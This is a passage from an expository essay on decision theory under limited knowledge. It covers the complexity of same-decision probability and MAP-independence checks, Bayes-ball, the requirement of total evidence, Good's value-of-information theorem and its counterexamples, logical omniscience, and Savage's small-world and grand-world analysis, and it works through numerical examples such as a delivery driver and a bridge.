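| B is false | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.26 |
| E is true | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44 |
| E is false | 0.30 |
| Both are true | 0.60 |

No single discovery raises the conclusion's probability to one half, so an agent who checked B and E separately would keep rejecting it. But if both are true, which has a probability of 0.24, the conclusion becomes more likely to be true than false.

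Checking 30 unobserved facts one at a time, when each may be true or false, takes 60 calculations, but checking every combination of them takes 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion. The agent does not have to check partial combinations, because the probability after learning some of the facts is an average of the probabilities after learning all of them. If all of those probabilities are above the threshold, their average is too.

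Checking 30 facts in pairs would take 1,740 calculations, since there are 435 pairs and four combinations for each. This would catch Kwisthout's case and the driver's, but it would miss a reversal that needs three facts, and there is no safe group size at which to stop. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 1998) describes a contest in which a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Seeing one coin leaves the probability of winning at one half, but seeing both shows whether the player has won.

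We can extend the contest to 30 coins, with a prize of 100 if the number of heads is even. A ticket costs 40. The chance of winning is one half, so the ticket is worth 50 and the player should buy it. After seeing any 29 of the coins, the player should still buy it, because the chance of winning is still one half. But half the time, seeing the last coin would reveal that the ticket is worthless. Someone who checked every combination of up to 29 coins would never find a reason not to buy.

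### How hard the check is in general

The coin contest is easy to analyse for anyone who knows its rule, even though it has a billion combinations. So a large number of combinations does not prove that a check is hard. Complexity theorists instead study how much work the best possible method would need as a problem grows.

NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. For example, one such problem asks whether a pile of weights can be split into two groups that balance. Finding the right split may take a long time, but checking it only requires adding up each group. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, but most computer scientists do not expect one.

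Another group, PP, consists of questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all combinations satisfy some condition. One satisfying combination is not enough to prove a "yes". Deciding whether a probability in a Bayesian network exceeds a given number is PP-complete, meaning it is in PP and is as hard as any problem in it.

Computing a same-decision probability involves one PP question nested inside another. For each combination of unobserved facts, the agent must work out whether the hypothesis would pass the threshold, which is itself a PP question. It must then find the total probability of the combinations that pass. Chen and colleagues report a 2012 proof that the problem is complete for the class PP<sup>PP</sup>. The superscript means that the problem would still be a hard question about majorities even for an imaginary computer that could answer any ordinary PP question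 in one step.

Kwisthout proves that a version of MAP-independence is complete for a related class, co-NP<sup>PP</sup>. For this problem, the same imaginary computer could quickly verify that independence fails, because one combination that changes the conclusion is enough to refute it. An agent trying to verify a model needs to confirm that independence holds, which has no such short proof because it requires that no combination changes the conclusion.

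Kwisthout's version of the question asks whether the joint probability of the conclusion and each combination of values is above one fixed number. This differs slightly from the original question, because a rare combination can fail the test even if the conclusion is the most probable one when that combination occurs. Kwisthout acknowledges the difference but thinks his version keeps what makes the original problem hard.

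His results also show that the yes-or-no versions of two problems, finding a most probable explanation and finding out whether some combination would overturn it, are both complete for the class NP<sup>PP</sup>. A fast method for either would therefore give a fast method for the other. By this measure, checking whether the conclusion could change is as hard as reaching it.

### A hard check in a simple network

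Chen and colleagues prove that computing the same-decision probability is NP-hard even in a naive Bayes network, a very simple kind in which several observations depend on one hypothesis and are otherwise independent of each other. The intrusion detector is an example. Updating a belief in such a network is easy, because each reading adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds.

The proof turns the weight-balancing problem into a question about sensors, with one sensor for each weight. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, a positive reading from the first sensor adds 3 to the base-2 logarithm of the hypothesis's odds, and a negative reading subtracts 3. The other two sensors add or subtract 2 and 1 in the same way. The hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, where this logarithm is 0, and the threshold is a probability of two thirds, where it is 1.

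The readings cancel out exactly when the weights balance, as in 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. All other totals are at least 1 or at most −1, and by symmetry these are equally likely. If no split balances, the chance of reaching the threshold is therefore exactly one half, and if some split balances, it is lower. For 3, 2 and 1 it is about 0.44. Anyone who could always compute this chance quickly could also find out quickly whether any set of weights balances. (The hypothesis starts below the threshold, so 0.44 is strictly the chance that the verdict changes, and the same-decision probability is 0.56.)

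The hard part here is finding the exact probability. Testing the sufficiency assumption only requires checking whether any combination of readings would reverse the verdict, which is easy in a naive Bayes network. The agent takes the least favourable reading from every sensor and adds up the effects. If the verdict holds under those readings, it holds under every other combination. This is why one calculation, with both weaker sensors negative, settled the second intrusion case. In a general network, the effects may not add up this way, so the shortcut can fail.

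### What cleverer methods achieve

All these results concern the worst case. If the usual assumptions of complexity theory are right, no method is always fast, but many actual problems may be easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, worst-case results are often the more reliable guide to difficulty unless one can say something fairly specific about which problems are likely to come up. An agent that always faced similar decisions might be able to do so.

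Chen and colleagues give a method that often avoids examining most of the combinations. It goes through the unobserved variables one at a time and tracks the highest and lowest results that the remaining variables could produce. Their example has three variables, and the decision stands if the log odds end at zero or above. A positive value for the first variable raises the log odds from 0 to 3. The other two can lower them by at most 1.22 each, which would still leave 0.56, so the method can accept all four combinations that begin this way without examining them. It can likewise reject a group of combinations if even the best remaining values would leave the log odds below zero.

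On a chess data set with 30 unobserved variables and 1.6 billion combinations, this method took 15.5 seconds. A full search of the combinations did not finish within the 20-minute limit. On a smaller network with 1.6 million combinations, the full search took 643 seconds. At that rate, the chess problem would have taken more than a week.

The method did less well when Chen and colleagues tried it on artificial networks of 100 variables, 25 of them unobserved facts to check. With a two-hour limit, it solved more than 70 per cent of these networks, while the full search solved none. It was fastest when the starting probability was far from the threshold, which is when an agent least needs a check. In the worst case, its running time still grows exponentially with the number of unobserved variables.

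An agent can also check only some of the variables. Kwisthout shows that testing one variable, or a small set together, is feasible whenever finding the explanation is feasible. This helps someone who already suspects a few particular facts, but it would not have helped the driver, who did not suspect the marathon.

### Finding irrelevant variables from the diagram

An agent can use the arrows in a Bayesian network to identify some irrelevant variables before calculating any probabilities. Shachter's Bayes-ball algorithm does this by sending an imaginary ball along the arrows from the variable of interest. The agent can ignore any variable the ball never reaches in a way that could carry information back.

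In Pearl and Paz's example of the two cars, the colour of the friend's car and the colour of the neighbour's car each have an arrow to a third variable, whether the friend mistakes one car for the other. To find out what is relevant to the colour of the friend's car, we start the ball there, and it follows the arrow to the mistake. If nobody has observed whether the friend made the mistake, the ball can only continue along arrows leading out of that variable. There are none, so it stops, and the colour of the neighbour's car is irrelevant. Once the friend has told her story, the mistake is an observed fact, so the ball bounces back along both arrows and reaches the neighbour's car, whose colour may now be relevant.

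The ball need not travel along any arrow more than once in each direction, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the diagram. Combinations of variables don't need separate checks, because, as Shachter notes, if the arrows make each of several variables irrelevant, they make the whole set irrelevant too. This does not hold for irrelevance that depends on particular numbers. In the coin contest, each coin alone is uninformative only because the coins are fair and the prize is for a match, but the two together determine the outcome.

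Shachter extends the method to decisions. In his example, someone chooses an act whose benefit depends on an unknown state of the world, and can first consult past records and the result of an experiment. Both may be worth knowing, but if the person can observe the state itself before acting, the algorithm classifies them as unnecessary for choosing the act.

Bayes-ball rules out only the variables that would be irrelevant whatever the probabilities were. The remaining variables might change a probability, but most of them may still be unable to change the decision. To find out whether they can, the agent has to calculate with the model's numbers, and so faces the harder problem again.

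### What the checks take as given

A same-decision probability considers only the unobserved variables in the model. If the analyst with the two sensors deleted the variables for whether each sensor works, and built the sensors' average reliability into the readings instead, the hypothesis would still have a probability of 0.88. But the cruder model would have nothing left to observe that could reverse the decision, so the same-decision probability would rise from 0.975 to 1.

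A missing arrow can have the same effect. In the earlier case, where the hypothesis had a probability of 0.599 and the same-decision probability was 1.0, the model has no arrow between the two sensors that had already read positive, so it treats their readings as separate pieces of evidence. If a wiring fault makes the second sensor repeat the first, each sensor is still as reliable as the model says, but the two positive readings provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability of the hypothesis is 0.55. Negative readings from the other two sensors would lower it to 0.46, below the threshold of 0.5, so the true same-decision probability is 0.70.

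Bayes-ball would not find the fault, because it uses the absence of the arrow to decide what is irrelevant. A search through every combination of values would not find it either, because it would calculate each probability from the same faulty diagram. An analyst who thought of the wiring could add it to the model and run the checks again, but the checks would then take the new model's variables and missing arrows as given.

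## What do idealised decision theories assume about the agent's knowledge?

Idealised decision theories describe agents who never need to check whether a decision model includes all relevant knowledge. An ideal agent's probabilities already reflect everything the agent knows, and the agent sees everything that this knowledge implies.

### The requirement of total evidence

Suppose that men between 50 and 60 have an 80 per cent chance of living another fifteen years, and men between 55 and 65 have a 70 per cent chance. Jones belongs to both groups, so it is unclear which figure applies to him. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (Suppes, 1966) uses a case like this to introduce the standard answer. Anyone who knows that Jones is in both groups knows that he is between 55 and 60, and should use the figure for men of that age instead.

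The philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the general rule in 1950 as the requirement of total evidence. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, puts it this way: to estimate the probability of a hypothesis rationally, a person should take account of all the relevant evidence available. If *H* is the hypothesis and *E* is that evidence, the person should use the conditional probability

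$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}.$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap thought the requirement belonged to the methodology of induction. On this view, it is a rule for people who apply probabilities, in addition to the laws that the probabilities obey.

Suppes argues that nobody needs the extra rule. In the standard theory, an agent who learns *E* replaces each probability *P*(*H*) with *P*(*H* | *E*), a step known as conditionalisation. The agent is then certain of *E*, and the laws of probability do the rest. For the driver, with *M* for "there is a marathon today", they require that

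$$P(\text{open})=P(\text{open}\mid M)\,P(M)+P(\text{open}\mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M).$$

If the driver is certain of the marathon, the last term is zero and *P*(open) equals *P*(open | *M*), which is 0.6. If the driver is also certain that the route crosses the bridge, the same reasoning reduces the probability to 0. A driver who is certain of both facts but gives the bridge a 0.9 chance of being open violates the laws of probability.

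But the forgetful driver breaks none of these laws, because the driver still gives the marathon a probability of 0.25 after reading that it is today. To exclude this case, Suppes needs a further axiom that anything a person knows or believes to have happened has probability 1 for that person. The ideal agent satisfies the requirement of total evidence because the theory assumes that the agent's probabilities already reflect everything the agent knows, which a real driver would have to check.

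Schurz similarly objects that someone who dislikes a barometer reading can ignore it and remain consistent by becoming less sure that the barometer fell. He also points out that people estimate probabilities by retrieving a few relevant facts from memory, so for them the requirement is substantial, because they must retrieve all the relevant facts they know. For example, a person who has seen two conflicting weather forecasts must not rely on one and forget the other.

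Suppes does not think he has solved the whole problem either. People receive far more information than they can attend to, and conditionalisation applies only to what they have already accepted as evidence. His example is someone who gazes sideways at the landscape for forty seconds while driving at high speed. This is plainly irrational, but he knows of no general principle for deciding what a rational person should attend to. Choosing a model's variables largely settles that question before any calculation begins.

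### Using evidence and gathering it

The requirement concerns evidence the agent already has, so the driver can meet it without telephoning the race organisers. Yet the best-known argument for it starts with gathering new evidence.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to a challenge that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 against the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that a champion will ride it, and another relative to that fact plus everything else the bettor knows. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence if both are correct.

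In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer with a proof that making a free observation before choosing never lowers expected utility. Ayer had asked about evidence a person already has. Good applied the proof to that evidence by comparing it to a written record, since consulting a record is itself an observation. If consulting the record is free, the person maximises expected utility by consulting all of it.

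Others had found versions of the proof earlier. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990), a note still unpublished when Ramsey died in 1930, showed that an agent can expect to benefit from free knowledge. Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931, and Savage proved the result in 1954.

Good's comparison with a record suggests that recalling a fact is a kind of observation. If so, recall can take a bounded agent time or effort, just as a telephone call can. The theorem then supports using all of one's knowledge only to the extent that recalling it takes neither.

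### Good's theorem

An agent can choose one of several acts now, or first learn the answer to a question at no cost and then choose. Let $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ be the possible answers, exactly one of which is true, and let $EU(A_j\mid E_k)$ be the expected utility of act $A_j$ once the agent has learned $E_k$. Good's theorem states that

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j\mid E_k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j\mid E_k).$$

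The left side is the expected utility of learning first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The right side can be written this way because the expected utility of a fixed act is the average of the values it would have after each answer.

To prove the theorem, let *A*\* be the act that is best now. After any answer, the informed agent can still choose *A*\*, and will choose something else only if it has a higher expected utility given that answer. So the informed agent's expected utility is at least as high as that of *A*\* after every answer, and therefore also when averaged over the answers, weighted by their probabilities. The two averages are equal exactly when *A*\* would still be a best choice after every answer with nonzero probability.

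The difference between the two sides is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning before choosing. The table lists this value for four free calls that the driver who has never read about the race might make.

| What the call reveals | Best act afterwards | Expected utility | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | bridge | 90 | 0 |
| Whether there is a marathon | bridge either way | 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 100 = 90 | 0 |
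| Whether the route crosses the bridge | bridge either way | 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 100 = 90 | 0 |
| Whether the bridge is open | bridge if open, road if closed | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 | 5 |

A call about the bridge is therefore worth making if the delay loses less than 5 points. Either answer about the marathon is worth nothing alone, but a call that gave both would also be worth 5 points, because together they reveal whether the bridge is open.

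If the theorem's conditions hold, the agent cannot rationally expect to lose by learning. The theorem concerns expected utility, so learning may still fail to improve the result on a particular occasion.

### When free information does harm

The observation must be free and must not otherwise affect the outcomes. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who can look up the villain of a crime novel before choosing between it and a biography. Looking is free, but it spoils the novel. The agent must also be sure to conditionalise on what the observation reveals and then maximise expected utility. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) extends Good's theorem to agents who learn from uncertain evidence, which makes something more probable without making it certain.

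The least obvious condition is that the possible answers form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a case where the answers don't form a partition. A clock has a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, but the face has no marks. Someone who glances at the clock can locate the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it is at 52, they learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53. These answers overlap because both are true when the hand is at 52 or 53.

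The agent is offered two bets, each costing 60 cents. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number and the other pays a dollar if it is at an even number. Before the agent looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning and an expected loss of 10 cents, so the agent should buy neither. Suppose the agent looks and the hand is at 53. The remaining positions are 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the bet on "even" now seems to have a two-thirds chance of winning and an expected profit of about 7 cents. The agent buys it and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, because the numbers on either side of an odd number are even, and vice versa. The agent can work this out in advance and should therefore refuse to look.

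One objection is that the agent could notice the pattern, since anyone who knew that the glance had left exactly 52, 53 and 54 open could infer that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that people do not learn from a blurred glance exactly which positions it has ruled out. If they did, they could read an unmarked clock precisely. Another objection is that people would consider the middle position more likely. With a suitable price for the bets, the example still works as long as each neighbouring position keeps a probability above one quarter.

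Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem is less obvious than it looks because it depends on eyesight not working this way. They do not claim that eyesight certainly does work this way. They also note that some theories let a rational agent care about how widely the possible outcomes vary, as well as about their average. Such an agent may have reason to decline free information even when the answers form a partition.

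They defend a different principle, that an agent should make an act depend on the true answer to a question whenever this is free. The agent does not have to learn the answer. For example, a navigation system might send the van over the bridge if the bridge is open and along the road if the bridge is closed. The driver can then switch the system on and get the expected utility of 95 without finding out about the marathon.

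### Should anyone try to use all the evidence?

McLaughlin (1970), in *Rationality and Total Evidence*, argues that conducting an inquiry to satisfy the requirement of total evidence would be quite unreasonable on any of the usual interpretations of that requirement. A rational inquirer should instead seek the optimal amount of evidence. This fits Good's theorem once observations take time or other resources, since a call worth 5 points is a mistake if it delays the medicine and the delay loses 6 points. But the inquirer then has to calculate how much evidence is optimal, which also takes time and effort.

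Schurz accepts that high costs can outweigh the benefit of new information. He defends the requirement against people who would ignore evidence they already have or could easily get. In his example, a hiker in a sunny area must decide whether to pack an umbrella. Packing one is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it does not, and going without is worth 0. With a 20 per cent chance of rain, packing it has an expected utility of −0.2, so the hiker should leave it behind. If the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95 per cent and the expected utility of packing it rises to 2.8. A hiker who prefers to go on believing in fine weather gives up that 2.8. Schurz stresses that the argument works for any utilities, and that it also covers predictions if the person values accuracy.

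McLaughlin and Schurz therefore disagree less than they first appear to, because McLaughlin's objection is strongest against an agent who postpones every decision until all the evidence is in, while Schurz criticises one who throws evidence away. The forgetful driver does neither. Both facts are in the driver's memory, but finding them takes effort, and the driver does not know they are there. Some theorists of bounded rationality go further than McLaughlin and hold that ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate as well as reduce the effort it takes.

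Schurz also describes a way to make most evidence unnecessary. Suppose a woodworking factory is hiring for a job that needs physical strength. Men are stronger on average, so the requirement of total evidence seems to mean that the factory should consider an applicant's sex. Schurz proposes testing each applicant's strength and anything else that directly affects the work. Once the factory has the results, an applicant's sex adds no information about how well they would do the job.

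Similarly, a driver who learns directly that the bridge is open no longer needs the marathon, the route or a colleague's running shoes as evidence about the bridge, so one well-chosen question can replace a long search of memory. But Schurz's method works only if the list of direct causes is complete or nearly so. A call about the bridge would not remind the driver that the van is almost out of fuel. To establish that the list is complete enough, the driver would again have to know that nothing important is missing.

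### Logical omniscience

An agent could recall every relevant fact and still fail to see what the facts imply. Dennett's first robot, for example, knew that the bomb was on the wagon but missed what this implied. Idealised theories exclude this failure too, by assuming that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The laws of probability build in this assumption because they require that every logical truth has probability 1 and that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first.

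Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and otherwise it contains $200. The definition of a square root determines the digit, so a logically omniscient agent knows what the box contains. If it contains $200, the agent treats the box as a certain $200.

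A real person might reasonably think each of the ten digits equally likely, and value the box at 0.9 × $200 = $180. Working out the digit first would let this person take the box if it was full and the $100 if it was not, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $100 = $190. The calculation is therefore worth up to $10. The omniscient agent would gain nothing from the calculation, because it already knows the digit. The standard theory cannot represent the benefit of working something out, or compare that benefit with the effort.

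Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give another case. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson should obviously look at the note, but the standard theory treats him as already certain of the solution, so even the slight effort of looking would be wasted.

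### Three ways to relax it

One response is to let agents treat logical impossibilities, such as the box being empty, as possible. Philosophers call these scenarios impossible worlds, and Lipman thinks that simply adding them all to the theory causes trouble. To model bets on each of the first 10,000 digits, the theory would need at least 100,000 states, and the supposedly limited agent would have to compare acts across all of them. The theory would also have to specify what the agent would prefer after learning a contradiction, such as that envelope A contains more money than B, B more than C, and C more than A.

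Lipman instead starts with the agent's preferences and infers which worlds the agent considers possible. If someone takes the $100, they must think the box may be empty, so the model includes an impossible world in which it is. Such worlds are part of the theorist's description of the choices, as utilities are, so Lipman does not have to explain how a limited agent could calculate with them. For the same reason, his model represents the limits that the person's choices reveal but gives the person no advice about whether to work out the digit.

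Elga and Rayo want to allow some logical ignorance, but not all of it. Watson may fail to solve the puzzle, but he should not think it more likely to be both sunny and windy than to be sunny. Requiring him to respect only the obvious implications would still demand too much, because a proof can reach a surprising conclusion through a series of obvious steps. If each statement in the series must be at least as probable as the one before, the last must be at least as probable as the first. Anyone who respects all the obvious steps therefore also respects every conclusion that such steps can reach.

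Elga and Rayo's solution is to give one agent several sets of probabilities, each for use in different circumstances. They compare two people who are trying to complete a word that ends in "MT". Both know how to spell "dreamt" and would immediately say that it ends in those letters if asked, but only one thinks of it while doing the puzzle. Elga and Rayo would say that both possess the information but only one has access to it for that task. They propose that an agent should maximise expected utility using whichever probabilities are available in the circumstances.

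This describes the forgetful driver well. If asked where today's marathon goes, the driver would say that it crosses the bridge. Yet while planning the delivery, the driver gives the bridge a 0.9 chance of being open. But the proposed rule uses only the probabilities available during planning, so it endorses taking the bridge. It explains how a sensible person could make the mistake, but doesn't give that person a way to notice it.

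Elga and Rayo also model thinking as a series of choices about what to attend to. In their example, Moriarty offers Watson the chance to stake £5 and win £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence simplifies to "it is sunny, it is windy, and it is not both sunny and windy". Watson does not see this at first, but each part he attends to makes a little more logical information available, until he sees that the sentence cannot be true and declines the bet. Whether to take the next step is itself a decision with an expected utility. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this threatens a regress, since deciding whether to think also takes thought.

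*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds more proofs. The paper treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays one unit if the statement is true. It requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the procedure kept underpricing statements of some easily recognisable kind, a trader could keep buying them and profit without limit, so the procedure must eventually correct the error.

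Procedures that meet this criterion assign probabilities that converge and, in the limit, obey the ordinary laws of probability. But the criterion would still hold if someone replaced the probabilities for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, because the resulting losses would be finite. So it does not ensure that the probability of a particular statement is reasonable when an agent has to act on it. The procedure that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is also far too slow for practical use.

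### Is an ideal that nobody can meet still useful?

Copying an ideal agent can be a mistake, because limited agents often need to do things that would be pointless for an ideal one. The ideal Watson gives the right answer without looking at the note. If the real Watson ignored the note too, he would have to guess, and would probably set off the bomb. Similarly, a driver with an unreliable memory should telephone to ask about things that an ideal driver would already know.

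The ideal can still guide an agent indirectly. Good's theorem gives a reason to look for information when looking takes little effort, and the value of information indicates which questions are worth the effort of answering. A driver can see that a ten-second call about the bridge is a good idea without knowing everything. Like the same-decision probability, however, this guidance covers only what is already in the model.

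The case for using the ideal as a standard of evaluation is stronger. The requirement of total evidence explains why the forgetful driver made a mistake and the driver who had never heard of the marathon did not. Ahmed and Salow make a related point with an old story about a dog that follows its quarry to a place where three paths meet, smells nothing on two of them, and takes the third. We can call this choice rational even though the dog doesn't know that it has beliefs, let alone that it is following a rule.

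That dog, however, meets the standard. No bounded agent can use everything it knows and see all that follows from it, so calling every such agent irrational may seem unfair. Schurz himself relies on the principle that a recommendation is reasonable only if the agent can follow it. He uses it to set aside puzzles in which a past event fixes the agent's choice, but it also seems to count against telling the driver to use a memory they cannot recall. Suppes concludes that an interesting concept of rationality must account realistically for human powers of perception and thought, and that the standard theory includes too little to do this.

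One reply is that evaluating a choice is different from blaming the person who made it. A teacher can mark a proof as invalid even if no student in the class could have found the error. Similarly, we can say that the driver's choice was 50 points worse than the one supported by everything the driver knew, and that the lapse was understandable. Elga and Rayo allow for something like this when they grant that only an omniscient agent might count as fully rational, but insist that looking at the note is still reasonable for someone with Watson's abilities.

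Even so, anyone who applies the ideal standard to a real choice has to establish what the agent knew and what that knowledge implied. This is easy in the driver's case, because the example lists the relevant facts. Suppes remarks that if Jones were a personal acquaintance, we might find it impossible to list everything we know that bears on how long he will live. Anyone who tried to list another person's relevant knowledge would have to stop somewhere, and would then be assuming that nothing left off the list would change the assessment.

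## When does a simplified decision problem give the same verdict as the full one?

Anyone who sets up a decision problem has to stop adding detail somewhere. Savage, whose axioms are the best-known foundation for expected utility theory, discussed this using two proverbs. "Look before you leap" is advice to plan for every contingency in advance, while "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" is advice to leave later problems until they arise.

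Taken to its extreme, "look before you leap" means choosing, once and for all, a detailed plan for the rest of one's life. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could come close to doing it. People cannot even plan a picnic or a game of chess that way. Yet his theory is about agents who look before they leap. He takes "cross that bridge when you come to it" to mean picking out a problem small enough to look at completely. He could not give general rules for picking out such problems, and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience, but he did work out the conditions under which a small problem correctly represents the large one.

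### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage calls the simplified problem a small world and the fully detailed problem the grand world. A small world ignores some distinctions between states, so each of its states is a set of grand-world states. For example, someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen can use a small world that contains just that egg. "The brown egg is rotten" is one state of that world, but it covers 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 states of the whole dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten.

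Small-world outcomes also leave out detail. In another of Savage's examples, Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. The convertible is fragile, and it will make up for this only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country. If someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the money. Owning the convertible is therefore a gamble on what else happens in his life, although the small world treats it as a certain outcome. Savage defines an act as anything that assigns an outcome to each state, so a small-world outcome, such as owning the convertible, is itself a grand-world act.

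Drechsler's *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (2012) explains the construction with a case from Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986). A cook is deciding whether to add a sixth egg to an omelette, and the egg may be good or rotten. The cook then remembers that the guest can tell whether an egg is less than 36 hours old. "Six-egg omelette" no longer describes a single outcome, because the guest will get an exceptional omelette if the eggs are fresh and an ordinary one if not.

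When an agent does not know which outcome a state would bring, Savage proposes splitting that state into more specific ones. A cook who is unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette can replace the two states, in which the egg is good or rotten, with four that also specify whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Drechsler argues that this remedy is not always available. Even where it is, the new outcomes usually contain further hidden uncertainties, and Savage suspected that nobody could get close to describing a final outcome.

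### When merging outcomes is safe

In the driver's model, crossing the open bridge had a single value of 100. Suppose this value really depends on whether a pharmacist is at the far end to receive the medicine. Crossing is worth 120 if the pharmacist is there and 20 if not, and the pharmacist is there with probability 0.8 when the bridge is open. The road leads to a different entrance, where a porter accepts deliveries at any hour, so taking the road is still worth 50.

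The driver can leave the pharmacist out of the model without changing the result, because 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 20 = 100, the utility that the simpler model uses in place of 120 and 20. With the pharmacist included, the bridge route has three possible outcomes and an expected utility of 0.72 × 120 + 0.18 × 20 + 0.10 × 0 = 90. Without the pharmacist, the expected utility is 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 0, which is also 90.

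The general condition is that the utility of each coarse outcome must equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it covers. If a coarse state $S$ covers the finer states $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, then for each act $A$

$$u(A,S)=\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(s_k\mid S)\,u(A,s_k).$$

If we multiply both sides by $p(S)$ and sum over the coarse states, the left side becomes the expected utility of $A$ in the small model and the right side its expected utility in the detailed one. Every act therefore has the same expected utility in both models, so the same act is best in both.

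Now suppose the pharmacists are on strike and the probability that one is there is only 0.3. Crossing is then worth 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 20 = 50, so the bridge has an expected utility of 0.9 × 50 = 45, and the road is the better choice. A driver who still values crossing at 100 gets the wrong verdict, even though the small model includes every state it needs and the correct probability that the bridge is open.

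The probabilities in the average must be conditional on the coarse state. Suppose the pharmacist walks to work over the same bridge, and so is never at work when the bridge is closed. The overall chance of finding the pharmacist is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A driver who used 0.72 in the average would count the chance of a closed bridge twice and value crossing at 92 instead of 100.

The averaging condition guarantees more than the same verdict. With the road at 50, the bridge is better as long as crossing is worth more than about 55.6, which is true whenever the chance that the pharmacist is there exceeds about 0.36. If crossing were really worth 60, a driver who valued it at 100 would overrate the bridge route by 36 points and still choose correctly. But the size of error that leaves the choice unchanged depends on what the other acts are worth. If the road were worth 80, the same error would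 give the wrong verdict.

### How a small world can give the wrong probabilities

Savage infers an agent's probabilities from its preferences between bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows must think rain more probable. This inference works only if the prize is worth the same in either case. But in a small world each prize is a grand-world act, whose value may depend on the weather.

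Suppose that a convertible is worth 30 to Jones if the summer is dry and 10 if it is wet, and that he thinks the two equally likely. The car is then worth 20 to him on average. A ticket that wins the car if the summer is dry is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to him. A ticket that gives him a 75 per cent chance of winning it in a draw unrelated to the weather is worth 0.75 × 20 = 15, so he is indifferent between the two tickets. Someone who treated the car as a single outcome would conclude that he gives a dry summer a probability of 0.75, when he actually gives it 0.5.

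Jones need not violate any axiom. If the only prizes are the car and nothing, and the drum holds as many tickets as anyone needs, his preferences between tickets fit all of Savage's axioms. Savage calls a small world of this kind a pseudo-microcosm, and one that also has the right probabilities a microcosm. For a pair of prizes $g$ and $h$, where $h$ is the better one, the probability $Q$ that we would infer for an event $B$ is related to the true probability $P$ by

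$$Q(B)=P(B)\,\frac{E(h-g\mid B)}{E(h-g)}.$$

Here $E(h-g)$ is how much better $h$ is than $g$ on average, and $E(h-g\mid B)$ is how much better it is on average if $B$ occurs. For the dry summer, this gives 0.5 × 30/20 = 0.75. The inferred probability is correct only if the average difference between the prizes is the same whether or not the event occurs.

The wrong probability does no harm while the only prizes are the car and nothing. The "dry" ticket is still correctly valued at 0.75 × 20 = 15, because the error in the probability cancels the error in treating the car as always worth 20. But using the same probability for other prizes can lead Jones to the wrong decision. Suppose he can pay 5 for a cash bet that returns 12 if the summer is wet. With his true probability of 0.5, the bet is worth 6 and he should accept it, but with the inferred probability he would value it at only 0.25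 × 12 = 3 and decline.

Using the true probability of 0.5 in the small model does not help if the car keeps its single value of 20, because both tickets then seem to be worth 10. To satisfy the averaging condition, the model must value the car at 30 in a dry summer and 10 in a wet one.

Savage could find no practical way to check his condition on prizes. Two prizes, one better than the other, would be enough if their values never varied, but an agent would need to know a great deal about the grand world to know that nothing in it affects a prize's value. He was confident in some cases, such as a lottery with numbered tickets in a drum, because the number drawn has no bearing on anything else in an ordinary person's life. He thought the danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real one was remote, but he considered the lack of a usable test a reason for caution.

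Drechsler notes that one can find the probability of a small-world state by adding up the probabilities of the grand-world states it covers or by inferring it from the agent's preferences. According to Drechsler, Shafer holds that nobody can verify that the two methods give the same result. The first method would require a list of grand-world states, which nobody has.

### Partition invariance

The driver can divide the possibilities into "open" and "closed", or into "open with the pharmacist there", "open with the pharmacist absent" and "closed". Each of these divisions is a partition. A decision theory is partition invariant if it evaluates an act the same way whichever partition the agent uses.

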